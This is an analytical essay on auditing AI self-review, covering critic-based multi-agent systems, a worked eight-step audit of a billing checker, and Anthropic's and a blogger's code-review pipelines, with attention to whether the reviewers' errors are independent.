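If voting helps one set of answers more than another, although the individual answers are no better, this suggests that their errors coincide less. The evidence comes from one small model on two tests, and Choi and colleagues did not measure the overlap in errors directly. A builder can easily measure it by comparing the kappa between two personas with the kappa between two plain calls. If they are about the same, the personas have changed only the style of the answers.

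### Critics in a team of rivals

Unlike personas, specialised roles each have their own job and often their own information. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues describe such a system at Isotopes AI, a company whose product analyses financial data. A planner writes acceptance criteria in advance, a user approves the plan, and critics for code, charts and final output can each veto the work. Writers and critics run on models from different vendors.

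Vijayaraghavan and colleagues studied 522 sessions. The first attempt passed in 130, and critics or users objected in the other 392. The code critic's objections led to an accepted result in 337 sessions, and the chart critic's and output critic's objections did so in seven each. Users rejected the results of the remaining 41. They report a success rate of 92.1% and say that the system intercepts over 90% of errors.

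The success rate includes the 130 sessions with nothing to intercept. Of the other 392, the critics resolved 351, or 89.5%. Nobody measured false rejects, so some of the critics' objections may have been mistaken. A session also counts as a success if the user overlooked an error in it.

The only comparison with a simpler system used one task, matching nine invoices to a company's expense records. A single agent found the right discrepancy in 6 of 10 trials and the full system in 18 of 20. Chance could produce a difference this large (p = 0.14 by Fisher's exact test). The full system took 4.2 minutes, against one or two for the single agent. The comparison did not include a vote among single agents.

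We can estimate how such a vote might have done from the reported trials, where the single agent gave a wrong amount in three and found no discrepancy in one. At those rates, a vote of five would be right about 68% of the time if the three wrong amounts were the same, and about 88% of the time, nearly matching the full system, if wrong amounts always differed. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues call their baselines illustrative, and results on this task can't show whether the roles were worth their cost.

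They also treat the critics' failures as nearly independent, partly because multiplying the rates for each layer gives the observed share of user rejections:

(392 / 522) · (48 / 392) · (41 / 48) = 41 / 522 = 7.9%

The code and chart critics left 48 sessions unresolved, and the output critic's miss rate of 41 in 48 comes only from those sessions. The 48 cancels when the miss rates are multiplied, so the product equals the observed rate however much the critics' misses overlap. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that independence is an approximation they have not proved. Testing it would require also running the output critic on the faulty work that the code critic caught, then comparing its miss rate there with its miss rate on the unresolved sessions.

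### SEPAL's three private teams

In *SEPAL*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to keep criticism from making the candidate answers alike. Three teams, each with an actor and a critic, work on the same question without seeing each other's work. One answers directly, another relies on evidence, and the third solves the problem and checks alternatives. Each actor revises its answer four times, and the program takes a majority vote over the three final answers. The teams start from the same small model, but each actor and critic receives its own further training.

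SEPAL answered 76.3% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and five sets of questions, and a single trained team answered 74.5% correctly. But SEPAL made 27 calls per question, while the single team made nine. SEPAL's three teams averaged 74.4% individually, no better than the single team, so the whole gain came from combining their answers in a vote. Ren and colleagues did not test a vote among three copies of the same team, which would show whether the different roles mattered.

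Their round-by-round results allow a fairer comparison. After one revision, SEPAL's three teams had made nine calls (three first answers, three critiques and three revisions) and were right 75.9% of the time. That is 1.4 points better than one team with four revisions, which also takes nine calls. The critics contributed too, since a vote over the three first answers scored only 72.6%. The comparison still lacks a vote over nine plain answers, and Ren and colleagues list the lack of equal-compute tests among the study's limitations.

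SEPAL measures independence by how often the teams gave the same final answer. Any two teams agreed on about 79% of questions, but this includes questions both got right. The published accuracies allow a better check, which is how often all three teams were wrong. This happened on 13.9% of questions on average, compared with about 3.7% if their errors had been independent within each combination of model and question set. Some questions are hard for any team, which explains part of the difference, but private conversations and separate training did not make the errors independent. Ren and colleagues did not measure how often the critics missed the same faults.

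### Paying for a record

Roles may still be worth using when they add no accuracy. In the fact-checking study, a vote of five got 196 of 300 claims right. Using the multi-role procedure's verdict where it reached one, and the single judge's verdict otherwise, got 195 right at a similar cost. In TeamBench, the full team scored only half a point more than a single agent. But a procedure with roles can show the evidence used, the objection considered and the points left undecided, whereas a vote returns an answer and a count.

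Pavlíček and colleagues note that professional fact-checkers want explanations they can verify, with the evidence named and any gaps stated. The financial system keeps a log that lets a user trace a figure back to the query that produced it and, if a source figure is later corrected, find the results that depend on it. A single agent could keep such a log, but defined handoffs between agents make it easier.

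The record can also mislead. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw none. Builders should therefore prefer records such as quotations, test logs and calculations, which a person can check against something outside the system, over a critic's general statement that the work is sound.

In the billing task, all five calls might return 31 euros, and the program would report a unanimous vote. The planner's specification contains the same mistake, but it spells out the rule, "divide the monthly price by 30", which a customer or an accountant can read and reject.

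## How to audit a one-model review process

An auditor of a one-model review process needs to know how many of the model's errors the check stops and how many more another check would stop. Such processes are common, but few companies measure them. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom answered every question. In the survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach users, and 24% said they track no review metrics at all. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies see review as a problem. The 47% figure doesn't show how many of the agents review in a fresh context.

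The eight steps below use one invented example. A subscription company uses a language model to tell customers what they owe. In a new call, the same model then reads each question and answer, and accepts or rejects the answer.

### Step 1: State which errors the check must catch

The auditor decides what counts as an error before looking at any results. Here, an answer is wrong if its amount differs from the correct bill. The auditor also separates slips, such as a lost day, from misreadings of the price rules, such as the thirty-day month, because they probably need different fixes.

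The test should give the checker only the information it has in ordinary use. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 searched four open-source projects for 21 known logic bugs, which are places where software breaks a rule it should follow. The model found 11 of them when it had only the source code, and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule to check. An auditor who describes the errors to the checker could therefore overestimate how many it would find in ordinary use.

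### Step 2: Collect the model's own outputs and establish the truth from outside

The auditor takes 1,000 recent answers as the model first wrote them, because later calls may have repaired the finished versions. For example, *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that on Anthropic's Claude Code team, an agent often fixes what a reviewer found before the code's author returns. The program therefore has to save each output before anything changes it.

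An accountant then works out the correct amounts without seeing the model's answers or the checker's verdicts. Of the 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong: 120 contain slips and 80 contain misreadings.

A program can sometimes check the answer instead. In the logic-bug experiment, the model had to submit an input that triggered the bug. A grading program ran the input on the software with and without the official fix, and counted the bug as found if the results differed. The researchers also tested whether the models remembered the bugs from training. Without seeing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. Old examples can make a checker look better than it is, because the model may remember them. The bugs were in existing software, so the results don't measure how well a model catches its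 own mistakes.

### Step 3: Measure false accepts and false rejects

The auditor runs the checker on all 1,000 answers, with the same instructions and context as in ordinary use.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 760 | 40 |
| Wrong answers: slips | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong answers: misreadings | 80 | 0 |

The checker passes 110 of the 200 wrong answers, so its own-error miss rate is 55%, plus or minus 7 percentage points. It rejects 40 of the 800 right answers, or 5%. Of the 870 answers it accepts, 110 (12.6%) are wrong, compared with 20% without a check. The 55% miss rate is an average across two kinds of error, and the checker catches three-quarters of the slips but none of the misreadings.

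Someone has to label the accepted answers too. In the LeadDev survey, 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Verifying the flags shows how many of them are mistaken, but all 110 missed errors are in the accepted answers.

Anthropic suggests comparing the defects a team catches before merging a change with those that reach production. This measure is useful, but it depends on someone noticing the missed defects. If customers complained about only half of the 110 wrong bills, the company would count 90 errors caught and 55 missed, and would conclude that the check catches 62% of errors when it actually catches 45%.

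Apparent false rejects also need checking, because an answer key can be incomplete. Imbue (2026), a company with its own code-review tool, describes a reviewer that correctly noticed a program repeating its set-up on every call. Fixing this improved the code but did not change any test result, so an auditor who relied only on the tests would have counted the reviewer's objection as a false reject.

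Auditors can apply this step to a new checker before its verdicts affect anything. TechRadar's *Good news for AI coders* reports that Anthropic advises customers to start its automatic approval tool in an observe-only mode. Auditors can then compare the tool's verdicts with the correct ones, provided someone also labels the changes it would have approved.

### Step 4: Compare with another model's errors

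The checker may be weak in general or especially bad at finding its own model's errors. To find out which, the auditor collects 200 wrong answers from a second model, again 120 slips and 80 misreadings, and gives them to the same checker without saying which model wrote them. The checker misses 60 of them, or 30%. The gap between the two miss rates is 25 points, plus or minus about 9.

The second model's errors may be easier to find, so the auditor runs the cross-check described earlier and has the second model check both sets too.

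| Checker | Misses among the first model's errors | Misses among the second model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 55% | 30% |
| Second model | 40% | 45% |

The first model misses 25 percentage points more of its own errors than of the other model's, and the second misses 5 points more. The average, 15 points, estimates how much worse a model is at finding its own errors. The first model's gap is 10 points above that average because its errors are harder for either model to find, so an auditor who used only the first row would have overstated the problem.

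### Step 5: Show the same work as the model's own and as a stranger's

The process already uses a fresh context for each check. To test whether the fresh context matters, the auditor repeats the check on the 200 wrong answers as a follow-up question in the conversations that produced them. The model accepts 134 of them, compared with 110 in a fresh context. It accepts 36 answers it had rejected and rejects 12 it had accepted. Sampling alone would change some verdicts, but about equally in both directions, so a split of 36 to 12 is unlikely to be chance.

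The auditor then returns to the fresh context and adds a sentence saying who wrote the answer. The checker accepts 111 of the answers when told it wrote them and 108 when told a stranger did, a difference too small to mean anything.

The company should therefore keep the fresh context, but it gains nothing by hiding the author's name. The 15-point weakness from step 4 appeared in a fresh context with no author named, so it probably comes from the model's weights.

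### Step 6: Remove the role

Good verdicts help only if the rest of the process uses them. In this process, when the checker rejects an answer, the program asks the model again and sends out the second answer without checking it. The 130 rejections lead to 60 corrected answers, but five right answers become wrong. The whole process gives 855 of 1,000 customers a right answer, compared with 800 when the auditor removes the checker, so the checker raises accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

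### Step 7: Run an equal-budget baseline

The process made 2,130 calls: 1,000 answers, 1,000 checks and 130 retries. For about the same money, the company could ask the model each question twice, ask a third time only if the two amounts differ, and return the most common amount. The amounts differ on 180 questions, so this takes 2,180 calls. This method gets 840 answers right.

Most of the 5.5-point improvement was therefore available without a checker. The checker and the vote differ on 75 questions, with 45 favouring the checker and 30 favouring the vote. Chance could produce a split like that (p is about 0.1). An audit with real data should also compare how many tokens each procedure uses.

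If the company withheld rejected answers instead of retrying them, the fair baseline would be to withhold every answer on which two calls disagree. That would leave 820 answers, 100 of them wrong, for an error rate of 12.2%. The checker has about the same error rate, 12.6%, but withholds fewer answers.

### Step 8: Add a second check and count what is new

The auditor runs the 870 accepted answers through an identical check in another fresh context. If the second check's misses were independent of the first's, it would catch 45% of the remaining 110 errors, or about 50. It actually catches 20, all of them slips, and rejects another 25 right answers. That is fewer than one error stopped for every right answer rejected, compared with more than two for the first check.

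Of the 200 errors, 90 pass both checks. The formulas for repeated checks then give *m* ≈ 0.22 and *s* ≈ 0.42, so this checker cannot detect about 84 of the errors. This is close to the 80 misreadings the auditor found by reading the answers. A third identical check would catch only about four more errors.

The auditor also tries the second model as the second check.

| Second check | Errors caught, of 110 | Right answers rejected, of 760 | Accepted answers that are wrong |
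|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 110 of 870 (12.6%) |
| Same model again | 20 | 25 | 90 of 825 (10.9%) |
| Second model | 46 | 35 | 64 of 789 (8.1%) |

The second model catches more than twice as many of the remaining errors, including 26 misreadings. But it caught 60% of all 200 errors in step 4, so if its misses were independent of the first model's, it would catch about 66 of the 110. It catches fewer, which suggests that its misses also overlap with the first model's, though less.

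### What the company may claim

| Claim | Does the audit support it? |
|---|---|
| "Our check reduces wrong answers from 20% to 12.6% of those we accept." | Yes, for this version of the model, these instructions and similar questions |
| "Our checker catches most errors." | No. It caught 45%, with an interval from 38% to 52% |
| "Two checks let through only 30% of errors." | No. This multiplies 55% by 55%. The measured figure is 45% |
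| "The checker favours its own work." | Only in the sense that it misses more of its own errors. Naming the author made no difference, so shared errors are a more likely cause than favouritism |
| "The review step beats spending the same money on extra answers." | Not shown |

The company can't describe the two identical checks as independent, even though each runs in its own context. It can say that they do almost nothing to catch misreadings of the price rules, so it knows where to spend money next. A rule in the model's instructions about the length of a month, or a small program that calculates the bill, is likely to help more than a third check. The auditor would then need a new sample, because the old one was used to choose the fix.

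### Anthropic's code review

Anthropic has described in some detail how it reviews changes to Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude writes about 90% of the program's code, according to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt. (This is not the Wang of KAPPA.) A typical change goes through these layers:

1. Claude runs the tests and builds the program. A second agent reads the change in a fresh context.
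2. The author opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. Automated tests then run on several platforms, and a failure blocks the merge.
3. Several Claude agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. A separate review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
4. A classifier estimates the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from no person, one or two. Some parts of the code always need a person.
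5. The tests run again on the latest version of the shared code. Anthropic's employees usually get new features first, and the team can quickly switch off or undo a faulty change.

This process uses nearly every kind of separation discussed so far, including fresh contexts and outside programs. The exception is different weights, since, as paddo (2026) points out in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the post never mentions a second company's model.

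Voting adds less safety than it might appear to, because the voting agents judge only the bugs that another agent has already reported. They can remove false alarms but can't find bugs that the first agents missed. If the first agents notice 60% of the real bugs and the voters confirm 90% of those, the review catches 54%. More voters would make the comments more trustworthy, but the review would still catch at most 60% of the real bugs.

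The agents in the product that Anthropic sells also share an input, a file called REVIEW.md. According to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, the file's text goes into every agent's instructions with the highest priority. It can tell the agents to skip certain folders or kinds of problem, so a badly chosen line would make them all miss the same problems. Findings in this version do not block a merge by default, and neither does a review that crashes or runs out of time. Customers who want a missing verdict to block a merge have to set that up.

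### Which of Anthropic's figures bear on independence

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team later had to revert (undo) fell by more than 40%. These figures measure the whole process, so they could reflect a good reviewer, better tests, smaller changes or a better maker. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the total number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. The team can also switch off a faulty feature without reverting its code, so the count may miss some faults. To learn what the Claude reviewers contribute, the team would have to remove them for a random sample of low-risk changes, as in step 6.

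Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. The first figure measures how often pull requests receive substantive comments, and the second is evidence that few findings are false alarms, although engineers may ignore bad comments without marking them. Neither figure measures how many bugs the reviewer misses, which could be most of them.

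@IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of the post, reports that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review and repair in a single night. When the team traced the places the reviewer kept flagging, about 59% were in code that had been there since the first review, so the reviewer was finding a few more old bugs in each round.

This is relevant to step 8. It shows that the reviewer's misses are partly random, so a repeated check by the same model can find something new. It doesn't show how many bugs survived all 50 rounds, which would reveal a shared blind spot. It also covers only one pull request.

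The team then changed its rules for repeat reviews. The share of internal pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%, and the average number of reviews fell from 2.08 to 1.32. That saves time and money, but a reviewer that reported fewer problems would produce the same improvement.

The team's evaluation set would give the closest thing to a measure of how often the reviewer misses its own model's errors. The set consists of changes that caused incidents or had to be undone, and engineers who know the code have confirmed where each bug was. Claude probably introduced most of these bugs, since it writes most of the code, and the evidence for them comes from what happened in use. The team runs the reviewer on the set every day and whenever it changes the reviewer's prompts, tools or model. @IT gives no score for the reviewer on this set and no comparison with another company's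 model.

A low score might reflect unusually hard cases, because the set contains only faults that got through review and that someone later noticed. If the team keeps only the changes that raise the score, as paddo describes, the reviewer may gradually overfit to these incidents. Holding back some incidents for an occasional final test would guard against this.

Human judgement differs most clearly from the model's, but people see only part of the work. Documentation and other low-risk changes can merge without a person's approval, so a dangerous change that the classifier rates as low-risk may reach users without a person reading it. A second classifier can still flag such a change for human review. According to @IT, the team has no automatic rule yet for tightening approval when reverts or incidents rise, and its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person's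 approval.

### The critic's 51 second reviews

paddo, a software developer who writes a blog, argues that votes from copies of one model are not independent. His own process adds a second reviewer: after Claude has reviewed a change, OpenAI's Codex, xAI's Grok or Google's Gemini reviews it too. Claude then checks their findings and discards the false ones, about one in four.

His logs from 20 September to 27 October 2026 contain 51 reviews in which a second model checked changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude confirmed. In 29, it found a serious one, such as a refund that the program counted twice or a file path that let one user read another's files.

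These logs show that Claude's reviews missed serious bugs, but they don't show that finding those bugs required another company's model, because paddo did not run a second Claude review on the same changes. Anthropic's 50-round case suggests that another Claude review would have found some of them. Similarly, techtrenches.dev's *AI Coding Pipeline* reports that two agents found eight problems in a plan, and a second pass in a fresh context found four more. In the same project, a reviewer caught a security hole in code that another instance of the same model had just written.

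The 51 reviews are also weaker evidence than they seem. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, and 12 of the 29 reviews that found any were of a single pull request. As paddo acknowledges, his Claude reviews ran at medium effort, and some code changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs may have been new. A small model extracted the counts from the reports. Claude, the model whose blind spots were in question, also decided which findings were real.

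The better evidence paddo gives for a blind spot comes from repeated runs. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. We would expect this pattern if Claude Opus could not see its own error, but the example concerns writing code rather than reviewing it, and paddo chose it to make his point.

He could supply the missing control fairly cheaply. For each of the 51 cases, he would take the version of the code that Claude reviewed, run a second Claude review in a fresh context at the same effort, and do the same with the other model. Someone who didn't know which model had reported each bug would then test whether the bugs were real. Anthropic says its reviews cost $15 to $25 on average, so the extra Claude reviews would cost about $800 to $1,300. If they found nearly as many new bugs as the other models did, the benefit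 would come mainly from reviewing the code a second time rather than from using a different model.
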